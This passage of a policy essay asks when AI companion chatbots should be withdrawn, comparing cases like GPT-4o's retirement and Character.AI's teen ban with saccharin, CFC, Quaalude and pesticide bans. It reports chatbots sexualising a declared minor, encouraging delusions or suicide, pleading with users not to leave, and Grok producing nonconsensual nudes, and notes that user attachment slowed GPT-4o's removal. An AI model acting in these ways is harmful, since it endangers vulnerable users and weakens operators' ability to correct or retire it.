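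One user in the same study told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and the chatbot continued to use sexual language. A company might therefore end open-ended chat instead of relying on a partial ban on sexual content, which works only if the chatbot reliably follows it.

There seem to be no published figures on where Character.AI's teenagers went after the ban. Some probably stayed by pretending to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, describes its age limits as weakly enforced and says that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Character.AI introduced new age checks with the ban, including software that estimates a user's age and identity checks for adults it mistakes for minors, but nobody outside the company appears to have measured how well they work. The ban could make things worse for a 15-year-old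 who gets past the checks, because the adult version lacks the protections that Character.AI had built for teenagers.

Character.AI probably found it easier to resist its users than OpenAI did in August 2025. Lawmakers and the parents suing it were pushing it towards the ban, and it could keep its adult customers. Anand said the ban "wasn't a very hard decision".

### Does attachment make a model harder to withdraw?

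Naito argues that once enough people regard a model as a companion, even a safety update feels to them like losing someone close, and the company may keep an old model running, even one with known faults, to avoid their anger. On this view, a company is freest to change a model before users become attached to it, and should measure attachment early.

When a company trains a model on the answers people like, the model becomes likeable, and people then defend it. The training that made GPT-4o popular may therefore have helped protect it from removal, even if nobody at OpenAI planned that and the model had no goal of surviving.

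The three cases support a moderate version of the argument, in which users' attachment makes withdrawal slower and harder but does not prevent it. Protests kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for 190 days longer than OpenAI had intended and persuaded Luka to restore a feature it had decided to remove. But OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, and Character.AI's ban went ahead despite its users' grief. Naito's data cover only two days, so they cannot show how long the obstacle lasts.

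Many users resent this argument because it seems to treat their objections as symptoms. Wu found that 13% of the posts making demands included a request to stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users, for example by calling them addicted or delusional. They have a point. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considers attachment to a chatbot unsurprising, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. A complaint can also be correct even if the person making it is in love with GPT-4o. We can check, for example, whether 15 days is long enough to move a writing project, or whether GPT-5.2 writes worse fiction.

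Users' claims that the model is good for them are harder to assess. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. He is best placed to describe what happened to him, but people whose delusions GPT-4o encouraged might also have praised it at the time, and those who died cannot post under #keep4o. The lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they cover only cases of alleged harm. We can't determine from either source whether GPT-4o saved more people than it harmed.

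In either case, the grief caused by withdrawal harms users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system and might mourn it as they would a friend. A company can reduce that harm by giving people time to prepare. In August 2025, one user in Lai's sample wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." The users who remained in February had two weeks to say goodbye.

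## Who should decide when users and critics disagree about the harm?

Brandon Estrella credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, while a mother suing OpenAI alleges that the model coached her son towards it. Both accounts could be true. People arguing about whether to withdraw such a model may disagree about the facts, such as how many users it saves and how many it harms. They may also disagree about how to weigh the benefits against the harm, or about who has the right to choose.

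Better evidence can settle only disagreements about facts. Two people could agree that a companion app makes most users happier and a few suicidal, but disagree about whether the benefit justifies the harm. They could also agree that using the app is a bad idea, but disagree about whether a government may stop adults from choosing to use it.

### Why the average does not settle it

Suppose ten million people use a companion app for a year. It gravely harms 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, and everyone else gets companionship they value at $20. Their gains total about $200 million. If we value each grave harm at $100,000, the losses come to $100 million, and the app does $10 of good per user on average. If we value each one at $1 million, the losses come to $1 billion, and the average user is $80 worse off. The break-even point is about $200,000 per victim, so people who agree on every fact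 can disagree about whether the app does more good than harm.

Agreeing on a figure would not end the argument either. If a second app gave each of its ten million users $10 of enjoyment and harmed nobody, it would have the same average as the first app at $100,000 per victim, but few people would find the two equally acceptable. The average also doesn't reflect whether the thousand victims were adults who knew the risk, fourteen-year-olds, or people who had never used the app.

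A one-in-10,000 risk of death can be worth taking for an adult who knows about it. US safety agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, based largely on how much people want to be paid for accepting small risks. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-10,000 chance of death is worth about $1,000. Someone who values the app's company at $20 should probably turn it down, but a lonely widower who values it at $5,000 might reasonably accept the risk. This is an argument for letting each of them decide, provided that they know the risk and it falls on them.

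Popularity is no better a guide than the average. The thousand victims could never outvote ten million satisfied users.

### Mill and the Maine liquor law

The classic argument for leaving the choice to the user comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. This is now called the *harm principle*. If a man's drinking harms only himself, his friends can warn him or beg him to stop, but the law should leave him alone. Forcing adults to do something for their own good is called *paternalism*.

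Mill thought that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that they find what they chose desirable, or at least bearable. He also distrusted majorities on questions of personal choice. People judge their own interests when they vote on how others may treat them, but they often go only by their own tastes when they vote on what somebody else may drink, so he thought they would probably interfere in the wrong place.

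Mill's main example was Maine's 1851 ban on selling alcohol, which several other states copied. He argued that the real loss of liberty was the buyer's, because a state that makes wine impossible to obtain might as well forbid people to drink it. This was his answer to the possible defense that the law restricted only selling, which affects other people. Similarly, an order telling Apple to drop a companion app is addressed to Apple, but the people who lose something are mostly the app's users.

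A British group that wanted a similar law claimed the liquor trade violated its members' "social rights". It said the trade caused disorder, created misery that taxpayers had to pay for, and surrounded people with moral dangers. Mill found this monstrous, because it would give everyone a right to perfect behaviour from everyone else, which would leave no one any freedom. He was probably right about the moral dangers, but the complaints about disorder and taxes are about more ordinary harms to other people.

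Mill opposed even taxes meant to discourage drinking, because a higher price amounts to a ban for anyone who cannot afford it. He accepted taxes on alcohol only to raise revenue the state needed anyway. He would therefore have rejected the economic case for taxing a harmful product instead of banning it, at least where the harm falls on the buyer.

### When may a government override the user?

Mill accepted harm to other people as a reason to interfere, but almost everything people do affects somebody. A father who talks to Replika all evening, for example, may neglect his children. Mill's answer was to act against the neglect rather than the habit, much as we punish a policeman for being drunk on duty but not for drinking at home.

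That answer is weaker when the harm is sudden and irreversible, as it could have been when Jaswant Singh Chail took his crossbow to Windsor. But withdrawing a product because a few people misuse it also hurts its innocent users. Mill discussed this problem for poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. He suggested that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. The provider of a hosted model that is good at hacking could keep similar records, although the developer of an open-weight model could not.

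Mill excluded children from his harm principle. Gaia Bernstein's *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, explains why AI companions may be especially risky for them. The parts of the brain that respond to social rewards develop quickly in adolescence, while those that govern impulse control mature only in the mid-twenties. Teenagers also learn social skills partly by arguing with their peers and being embarrassed in front of them, and a companion that always agrees with them offers little practice.

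The best objection to a ban is that it might take away something that helps users. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that young people would lose the round-the-clock support that a safe companion can provide. It cites a survey in which 72% of respondents had tried a companion, though trying one is very different from relying on it. Reason's *Lawmakers Want to Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes a similar complaint that the CHAT Act, a US Senate bill, could keep teenagers from AI therapy tools by treating those tools as companions.

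A child's immaturity is a good reason for adults to decide, but it doesn't determine which adults should decide or what they should choose. The CHAT Act would leave much of the choice to parents. Bernstein thinks parental consent is too weak because children routinely get around it and companies have little incentive to enforce it. Even *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, which raises concerns about companions in Issues in Science and Technology, acknowledges that we do not yet understand the risks well.

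**Addiction and impaired choice.** Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, we should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think clearly. Mill also held that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the right to give up all future freedom.

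Some AI companions are built to make leaving difficult. Bernstein quotes one that answered a user's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" If a company designs its product this way, continued use is weaker evidence that users want to stay.

But critics can call any attachment they dislike an addiction, as many GPT-4o users complained. It would be fairer to ask users whether they want to cut down but can't. If many say yes, a company could first let them set usage limits that are hard to undo later. That would help people who want to cut down without taking the companion away from those who don't.

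**Deception by the seller.** Mill thought that labelling a poison does not restrict liberty, because a buyer cannot wish not to know what is in the bottle. If a company hides evidence that its chatbot makes suicidal users worse, those users never agreed to that risk. The objection is that telling users the truth remedies the deception. Once they have seen the evidence and decided to stay, the earlier deception no longer justifies withdrawing the product, unless they became so attached while misinformed that they can't weigh the warning properly.

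Mill was less sure about sellers who profit from excess. He thought the liquor trade's interest in drunkenness justified restrictions on sellers, but not Maine's ban on selling alcohol, because moderate drinkers needed somewhere to buy it. By analogy, a government could forbid AI companions from begging users to stay, while letting the services continue.

### Fake nudes and adult companions

Sexualised images made without consent are a much easier case than adult companions. The women whose photographs Grok altered had not accepted any risk, so the objection to paternalism does not apply. Avoiding Grok themselves would not have protected them, nor would warning its users.

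The weighing is easier too. If the thousand victims in the invented example were women shown in fake nudes, the users' $20 of enjoyment would come from the act that harmed the women, and most people would give it little or no weight. The facts are easier to check, because testers can submit photographs and count how often the tool complies. People can still disagree about where to draw the line, such as whether to allow a satirical picture of a politician or whether to block all of Grok to stop one function.

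When adults use AI companions, the person at risk is usually also the person who benefits, and the evidence of harm is much less clear. Citing a study by Jason Phang and colleagues, Bernstein writes that moderate use may have some advantages but that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness. But participants in that study's month-long experiment chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

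Companions can also harm people other than the user, but apparently not often enough to justify closing them to everyone for that reason. For adults, the better default is probably to leave the choice with the user, require honest warnings, and ban design features that make it hard to leave. A government that wants to go further should have to show that many users cannot make a real choice, not just that they are very attached. Evidence that a large share of users had tried to stop and failed would make the case for withdrawal much stronger.

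### Are the critics really worried about harm?

Users may suspect that a ban is really a judgment on what kind of people they are. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield made a similar argument about alcohol in his 1963 book *Symbolic Crusade*, where he interpreted the American temperance movement as an attempt by its middle-class members to defend their declining social status. On this view, a ban on alcohol publicly confirmed that sobriety was the respectable way to live, so its supporters could value the ban even if others kept drinking.

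Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, consider this interpretation a great improvement on earlier accounts that treated temperance as mass hysteria. But they object that it drew historians' attention away from the campaigners' stated aims, the rules they tried and how well those rules worked. Temperance was also a long, well-organised campaign with practical goals. The health evidence supports their criticism, since alcohol was killing people, whatever else its opponents wanted.

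Concern about status can motivate both sides of a dispute about AI. Some critics may find it embarrassing or pathetic that an adult has an AI boyfriend, and some users may defend a chatbot partly because they feel insulted. These motives aren't evidence about whether the chatbot is harmful, but they affect whether the two sides can compromise. A critic who mainly wants less harm should be willing to accept a safer chatbot, while one who thinks such relationships are shameful will still object to it.

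### Why enforcement depends on agreement

People who think a law is wrong, or feel that it insults them, are less likely to help enforce it. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, built a mathematical model of this. Each person in the model chooses a level of some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a partner at random. People do worse the more their behaviour differs from their partner's, and everyone does worse as the average level rises.

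The law sets a limit, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come down to it. The authorities rely partly on private reports to catch people. A law-abiding person gains from reporting a partner who breaks the law, because the partner then has to behave more like them. In the version published later, Acemoglu and Jackson describe how law-breaking can snowball. When more people break the law, fewer report it, which makes breaking it safer and encourages others to break it too.

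A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten people know about each violation, and each of them who obeys the law has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 10% of the population breaks the law, nine of the ten obey it on average, and the chance that at least one reports the violation is 37%. If 60% break the law, only four of the ten obey it on average, and the chance falls to 19%. If 90% break the law, only one of the ten obeys it on average, and the chance falls to 5%.

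A law far stricter than people's habits can therefore backfire by turning most potential informers into offenders. "The abrupt tightening of laws causes significant lawlessness," Jackson told Stanford News (2014). In the model, tightening a law gradually can work better because it gives people time to change their habits.

The real-world evidence for the model is mostly illustrative. In a summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Jackson note that Greeks evaded 30% of their taxes in 2011, compared with 7% in Britain, and seemed less willing to report evasion. But the countries also differ in many other ways, including how many people are self-employed and how well the tax office works.

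Private reports matter less for a service like ChatGPT, since a regulator can find OpenAI and test the chatbot without help. They matter more for small offshore services and for violations that only a user or an employee would see. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has a strong reason to report the tool that made it. Hardly anyone would report a widower for talking to an illegal AI companion at home. If the companion started encouraging him to harm himself, he might also keep quiet, because he could get into trouble and lose the companion if he reported it. A government that bans a companion should therefore probably not punish its users.

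### Saccharin in 1977

In 1977 the US public stopped the government from banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and later evidence suggests the public was probably right about the risk.

Canadian researchers had found bladder cancer in rats that ate very large amounts of saccharin. The Delaney clause, a 1958 law, required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress had therefore decided in advance that no benefit could outweigh a cancer risk. The FDA announced a ban on 9 March. Supporters of the ban had a serious argument, because the FDA estimated that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year (Park, 1977, *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney*).

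However, the FDA had banned the main alternative, cyclamate, in 1969, so saccharin was the only approved artificial sweetener left, and shoppers cleared the shelves of it. Time reported that one man asked a Houston supermarket for 1,000 cases of Sweet'n Low, and that two out of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices were about saccharin. Representative Barbara Mikulski, who had just lost 50 pounds, said the ban reminded her of Prohibition and imagined speakeasies selling diet soda.

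In April, the FDA offered a compromise that would have allowed saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drinks, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. Congress wanted fewer restrictions. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law in November, barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of the existing cancer studies. It required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals and ordered new studies, including one of whether artificial sweeteners had any health benefits. Later laws extended the moratorium.

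Many opponents of the ban pointed out that a person would have to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. This argument was weaker than it sounded, because researchers use very large doses to detect small risks. If the FDA's estimate was right, saccharin would give bladder cancer to roughly one American in 2,600 over a 70-year life, and an experiment on a few hundred rats at ordinary doses would almost certainly miss a risk that small.

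The better argument came later. Large doses of sodium saccharin produce a solid in rats' urine that damages the bladder lining and leads to tumours, but human urine is different enough that this should not happen in people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer accepted this explanation in 1999. The US National Toxicology Program, which had listed saccharin as a likely human carcinogen in 1981, removed it from the list in 2000. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010) quotes the programme's conclusion that human studies showed no clear link with bladder cancer, though the programme could not absolutely rule out a risk.

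Some scientists disagreed. CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* notes that the programme's advisers had voted 4–3 against removing saccharin in 1997, and that a large National Cancer Institute study had found a link with bladder cancer. But regulators have since become more relaxed. According to *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, Europe's food safety authority now accepts a daily intake of up to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up from 5.

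The saccharin case does not show that users are generally good judges of risk. Nobody writing to Congress in 1977 could have known about the chemistry of rat urine. Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that announced saccharin's removal from the list of carcinogens, still called the original listing "prudent" in the Los Angeles Times article *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. Congress's delay was a gamble that turned out well. If the FDA's estimate had been correct, each year of delay would eventually have caused about 1,200 more cancers.

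It also chose a policy that it could change when better evidence arrived. The label gave consumers a reason to switch, and many did after aspartame came on the market in 1981, partly for the taste and partly because they worried about cancer. Those who still wanted saccharin could buy it.

Critics of a chatbot may face a similar problem with evidence. Researchers often test companion chatbots with scripted conversations, and a chatbot's terrible behavior in a script may be as poor a guide to harm in real users as the rat studies were to harm in dieters. But scripts can also miss harm that builds up over months, so these tests could either overstate the harm or understate it.

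### Does calling a ban a recall help?

Bernstein proposes treating bans on companion chatbots as recalls, because most proposed bans, she argues, would only take companions with unsafe designs off the market for minors until the companies fixed them, much as a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes. A bill that closes companion accounts to minors is a partial ban, but it also ends existing use, so it is fair to call it a recall for minors.

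The proposal would make companies prove that a new companion is safe before launching it, by showing that it has adequate safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. A regulator could order existing companions off the market until they met the standard, and companies would have to report harms and patterns of use. Bernstein expects few forced recalls, because makers of cars and medical devices usually act voluntarily when they know the government can compel them. A company could often fix a companion with a software update.

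She also stresses that a refusal need not be final. The FDA initially turns back more than a third of drug applications with a list of problems to fix, and most companies that resubmit eventually get approval.

Treating an AI companion as a defective product could have practical benefits. Companies have the best data on what their chatbots do to people, so it makes sense to require them to produce it. The approach may also help in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user through the design of their services. Users might find a recall less insulting because it blames the company instead of them, which might lead more of them to cooperate.

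But the proposal settles the factual disagreement only by deciding who loses when the evidence is unclear, and for rare harms the evidence may stay unclear for a long time. Suppose ten in every 10,000 people like the app's users would have a breakdown in a given year without it, and the app adds one more. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 1.6 million people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. No company could run such a trial before launch, so a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or monitor the app after millions of people were using it.

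Saccharin would probably have failed this kind of test in 1977. The sweetener might then have stayed off the market for two decades, and researchers would have had fewer people to study.

The proposal also leaves open how much harm is acceptable. Drug regulators approve medicines with dangerous side effects if the benefits are large enough. Bernstein's conditions for companions concern only harm, so a regulator would still need a rule for counting someone like Estrella. People who think adults should make this choice themselves would still object to the proposal, because it gives the choice to a regulator. Bernstein acknowledges that a recall for adults might have to be narrower, and gives as examples bots that encourage suicide, induce psychosis or operate without safeguards.

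The word "recall" fits best when a company can fix the fault and keep the product. For example, it can train an AI companion not to encourage suicide and then bring it back. But if the regulator objects to users' attachment to the companion, as with Doubao's characters, the companion may never return, and its users would be right to call the recall a ban.

Bernstein's best argument for acting early is that every month of delay lets more people become dependent, which makes a later withdrawal more painful. Congress instead left saccharin on sale during the research. But dieters could have gone back to saccharin unharmed after a ban, whereas someone who loses an AI companion may permanently lose years of shared memories. A regulator that is unsure could stop new sign-ups during the research and let existing adult users stay. If it had to suspend the service for everyone, it could require the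 company to keep users' data so that a safer version could restore those memories.

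## What did successful withdrawals have in common, and does AI share it?

A withdrawal can succeed in one way and fail in another. Purdue's original OxyContin tablets left the market as planned, but deaths from heroin cancelled out the lives saved. We therefore need to check whether people largely stopped using the product, whether total harm fell, including harm from whatever replaced it, and whether the rule lasted. American Prohibition did poorly at getting people to stop drinking, its effect on total harm is still disputed, and it lasted less than fourteen years.

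Four other withdrawals did much better. They removed a family of industrial gases, a sleeping pill, several farm poisons and a smartphone.

### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They do not burn and are not very poisonous, so the people who used them had no complaint. The harm happens high in the atmosphere, in the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, one chlorine atom from a CFC can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

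IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) traces the withdrawal of ozone-depleting substances back to consumer boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s. In 1987 twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase the substances out, and 197 had ratified it by 2012. The world was making more than 1.8 million tonnes of them a year at the time of signing, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, and about 99% of that production has since ended.

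The treaty phased out the main CFCs gradually, on a timetable set out in UNEP's *Annex A*. Developed countries had to freeze production and consumption at the 1986 level in July 1989, cut them by 75% by 1994 and end them by 1996. Developing countries had until 1999 to freeze, 2005 to halve and 2010 to stop. Both groups could ask for exemptions for essential uses. Richer countries also paid for much of the change in poorer ones. By March 2007 they had pledged more than $2.2 billion to a fund that had approved over 5,500 projects, according to CETESB (2014), São Paulo state's environmental agency.

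CFCs were a good target because making them takes a chemical plant, and a few companies owned most of the plants. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The big producers also had the skill to develop the replacements, so the ban gave them something new to sell. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

Most importantly, people wanted cold food, not CFCs, and a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold. But many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to phase those down too.

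Some people broke the rules on CFCs. The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, and smuggling soon began. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes an American operation called Cool Breeze that uncovered a series of illegal shipments centred on Florida, particularly Miami. Years after the final deadline, scientists noticed that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, were rising. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The worldwide increase was between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year. BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* reports that one factory owner in Shandong had used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the substitutes. He said he had only learned the year before that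 it damaged the atmosphere.

Even the higher figure is less than 1% of what the world produced in 1987, and emissions fell again after China cracked down. EIA (2021) still warns governments not to take the ozone layer's recovery for granted. A larger problem may be that the treaty still lets chemical companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they expected the use to decline and very little of the substances to leak. But the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

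The ozone hole is a noisy measure of success because it varies from year to year. In 2025 it was one of the weakest in over two decades, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 2026) attributes the hole's size that year to unusual winds, and quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

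### Quaaludes

Quaalude was a brand of sleeping pill containing the drug methaqualone. Teenagers took it with alcohol to get a drowsy high, and some stopped breathing. By 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked Quaalude use second only to marijuana use and believed that 80 to 90% of world production went into the illegal trade, according to Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*.

The government had already tried ordinary restrictions. In 1973 it put methaqualone in a tightly controlled class of medicines, and the DEA lowered the production quota every year. But thefts from warehouses and careless prescriptions kept the illegal market supplied, according to Points, a website on the history of drugs. So-called stress clinics sold prescriptions for about $100 in cash, and traffickers in Colombia pressed counterfeit pills.

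Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, saw that Quaalude traffickers could press pills but could not make the powder in them, which came from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China. He travelled to each country and persuaded its government to shut down the trade. In the United States only one company still made the prescription pill, and Congress banned it in 1984. By then Quaaludes had almost disappeared from the American market.

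"We beat them," Haislip later told PBS. He was an official judging his own work, but the claim is fair about the product itself. We can be less sure that total harm fell, because nobody seems to have measured what Quaalude users took instead. Patients lost little, since doctors had already begun prescribing other sleeping pills. The withdrawal succeeded mainly in America, and illegal producers in South Africa and India still make counterfeit versions.

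The DEA expected to repeat this with methamphetamine. Its key ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, also came from a few large manufacturers. But millions of people took them for colds, and the 1988 law that controlled the chemicals exempted cold medicines, so traffickers bought the pills and extracted the ingredients. When governments later tightened the rules, Mexican producers switched to a recipe that used neither ingredient. Frontline reports that experts think the epidemic would probably never have happened if the government had followed the Quaalude strategy from the start. They may be right about the early years, but the switch to a new recipe suggests the strategy would have worked only for a while.

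### Sri Lanka's pesticides

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused most of the deaths, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how the country made its policy. Small farmers kept pesticides at home, so a person could drink them on impulse during a crisis that might have passed within hours. Doctors could often do little for people who had swallowed the most toxic products.

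In 1995 and 1998 the government banned three pesticides that were causing many severe poisonings and left less toxic ones on sale. By 2005 the suicide rate had fallen to 24 per 100,000. Many people still poisoned themselves, but more of them survived. The less toxic pesticides therefore had low relative harm, although people used them in the same way.

Further bans, phased in between 2008 and 2011, covered dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* used police records to track suicides afterwards. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused all of that rise, it offset only about one-twentieth of the fall. The researchers estimate that there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than the earlier trend would have produced, with a plausible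 range of 574 to 1,389.

They compared Sri Lanka with its own past, not with a similar country, so other changes, such as the end of the civil war in 2009, may have contributed to the fall in suicides. But peace alone would not explain why nearly all of the fall was in pesticide deaths. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the country has cut its suicide rate by 70% since 1995 and saved 93,000 lives, mainly by regulating pesticides. It did this in steps, so when people began to use another product for self-harm, the regulator could ban that one as well.

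Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, found no drop in crop yields after the bans of the 1990s. The obvious objection to the bans was that farmers would lose their crops, but farmers had other products that killed the same insects.

Sri Lanka also tried a withdrawal without a substitute. In April 2021 the government abruptly banned imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Rice harvests fell sharply, farmers protested, and the government dropped most of the ban after about seven months.

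### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016. By mid-September, the batteries of at least 35 phones had caught fire or exploded, according to *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues* (Weiss, 2016). Samsung replaced the phones, but some of the replacements also caught fire, so in October it discontinued the model and recalled both the original and replacement phones.

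Galaxy Note 7 owners could get a refund or another Samsung phone, and Samsung (2016) mentions a financial incentive for taking part. TechRadar's *Still using your Galaxy Note 7?* reports that most people who returned a phone in the United States chose another Samsung. The company also made the remaining phones steadily more annoying to own by limiting how far the battery would charge and sending pop-up warnings. On 19 December, when owners had returned more than 93% of the American phones, it began sending an update that stopped the rest from charging or working as phones.

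The US recall covered about 1.9 million phones, so some 130,000 had not been returned. Verizon, the largest American carrier, at first did not plan to send out the update that disabled charging, according to Fortune (2016). It worried that customers could be left unable to call for help over the holidays, but it sent the update in January. In South Korea, Samsung had recovered almost 97% of the phones by March 2017, when it announced that it would disable charging there too, according to SamMobile's *Samsung will completely disable Galaxy Note 7 battery charging later this month* (2017).

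Samsung's withdrawal succeeded mostly because of refunds and exchanges, although the disabling update gets most of the attention. Samsung had to persuade customers because it needed them to send their devices back. The provider of a hosted AI service can cut off everyone's access on the first day, so it has much less reason to offer users anything.

### Six conditions

These cases suggest six conditions that help a withdrawal succeed. The table sets them against the results and adds alcohol as a failure.

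| | CFCs | Methaqualone in the US | Pesticides in Sri Lanka | Galaxy Note 7 | Alcohol in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product disappeared** | Almost | Almost | Largely, for the banned products | Almost | No |
| **Total harm fell** | Yes | Probably, but unmeasured | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| **Rule lasted** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 14 years |
| **Adequate safer substitute** | Other gases | Other sleeping pills | Less toxic pesticides | Other phones | None that most drinkers accepted |
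| **Few suppliers** | Yes | Yes | Importers the government could control | One | Few legal brewers, then many illegal ones |
| **Hard-to-copy input** | The gas | The powder | The active chemical | The phone | None |
| **Visible harm to others** | Yes, once scientists had measured it | Some, such as car accidents | Little; mostly to the user | Fires | Yes, mixed with harmless use |
| **Time and help for users** | Years, and a fund | Patients could change pills | Phased bans | Refunds and exchanges | A year's notice |
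| **Cooperation across borders** | Nearly every country | Four governments abroad | Mainly import controls | Carriers and regulators | Weak |

A safer substitute is probably the most important of these. All four successes had one, and alcohol did not. A substitute is easiest to find when people want what the product does rather than the product itself. A farmer who sprays paraquat wants to kill weeds, which another product could also do, but a drinker wants alcohol, and a woman who has talked to the same AI boyfriend for two years wants that particular one.

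Having few suppliers and an input that is hard to copy makes a ban easier to enforce. Prohibition easily closed the legal breweries, but drinkers could make their own alcohol. Quaalude dealers, by contrast, had no substitute for methaqualone powder, the drug's active ingredient.

Visible harm to others helps a government win support for a withdrawal, but Sri Lanka withdrew pesticides that did little visible harm to others. Few farmers were attached to a particular pesticide, so the government did not need to win a long argument about personal freedom.

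These four cases are weak evidence for what makes a withdrawal succeed. They are well known because they worked, and failures may share the same features. If all four had few suppliers, but so did forty failed bans that nobody writes about, then a ban on a product with few suppliers would succeed only about one time in eleven. Methamphetamine is one such failure, where the same agency followed nearly the same plan. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions, especially when the successes met most of them at once. A better study would list every ban of a certain kind before looking at how each one ended.

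The conditions still deserve some weight because we can see how each one works. When substitutes exist, fewer users switch to something worse, and when there are few suppliers, only a few companies have to comply. But the table is better for identifying what a proposed withdrawal lacks than for predicting whether it will succeed.

### Do bans only postpone technologies?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, thinks most bans on technology are a waste of effort. Collins (2012), in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, summarises his view that prohibitions do not work and are usually gone by the next technological cycle. People in different places independently invent the same things, as they did with agriculture and the light bulb, so a technology that one society refuses will arrive anyway. He prefers to test new technologies, watch them and redirect them to better uses. His session at the SXSW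 festival in 2016 made the stronger claim that "prohibiting the inevitable always backfires".

Kelly also argues that technologies, unlike species, hardly ever go extinct, because people can revive them. In Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*, a public conversation about his book, he gives DDT as an example of a technology that can be put to better use. He says that spraying this insecticide over millions of acres of cotton was a terrible use of it, but that spraying it around houses prevents malaria with little harm to the environment.

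Total production of ozone-depleting substances is still down by about 99% after nearly forty years. But manufacturers still knew how to make CFC-11, and some factories in China went back to it when the substitutes cost more, which partly supports the argument that withdrawal only postpones a product's use. The claim that withdrawal always backfires is wrong about CFCs, Sri Lanka's pesticides and the Note 7.

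His argument works better for broad kinds of technology than for particular products. In these bans, governments and companies took away only one way of providing refrigeration, pesticides, sleeping pills or smartphones, and all four technologies survived. DDT fits the same pattern, since moving its use from cotton fields to houses would be a partial ban. On this reading, AI companions will probably remain, but a companion designed to stop its users from leaving could still be withdrawn.

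Collins doubts even the broad version. If a landscape has a single peak, every climber ends up there, but if it has many, where you finish depends on where you start. Several societies may have arrived at the same invention only because they started near the same peak. Collins adds that some inventions seem to have needed outside help to spread. The wheel, for example, reached North America with people from Eurasia.

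The phrase "only postpone" also implies that delay is worth little. A reader replying to Fake (2011), in *Technology is both constructive and destructive*, disputes this with an argument from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. England survived industrialisation partly because reformers slowed it down, and a delay of 25 or 100 years may give a society the time it needs to adjust. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and for somebody in Sri Lanka who reaches for pesticide in despair, one night can be enough for the crisis to pass.

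### When the buyer could simply stop

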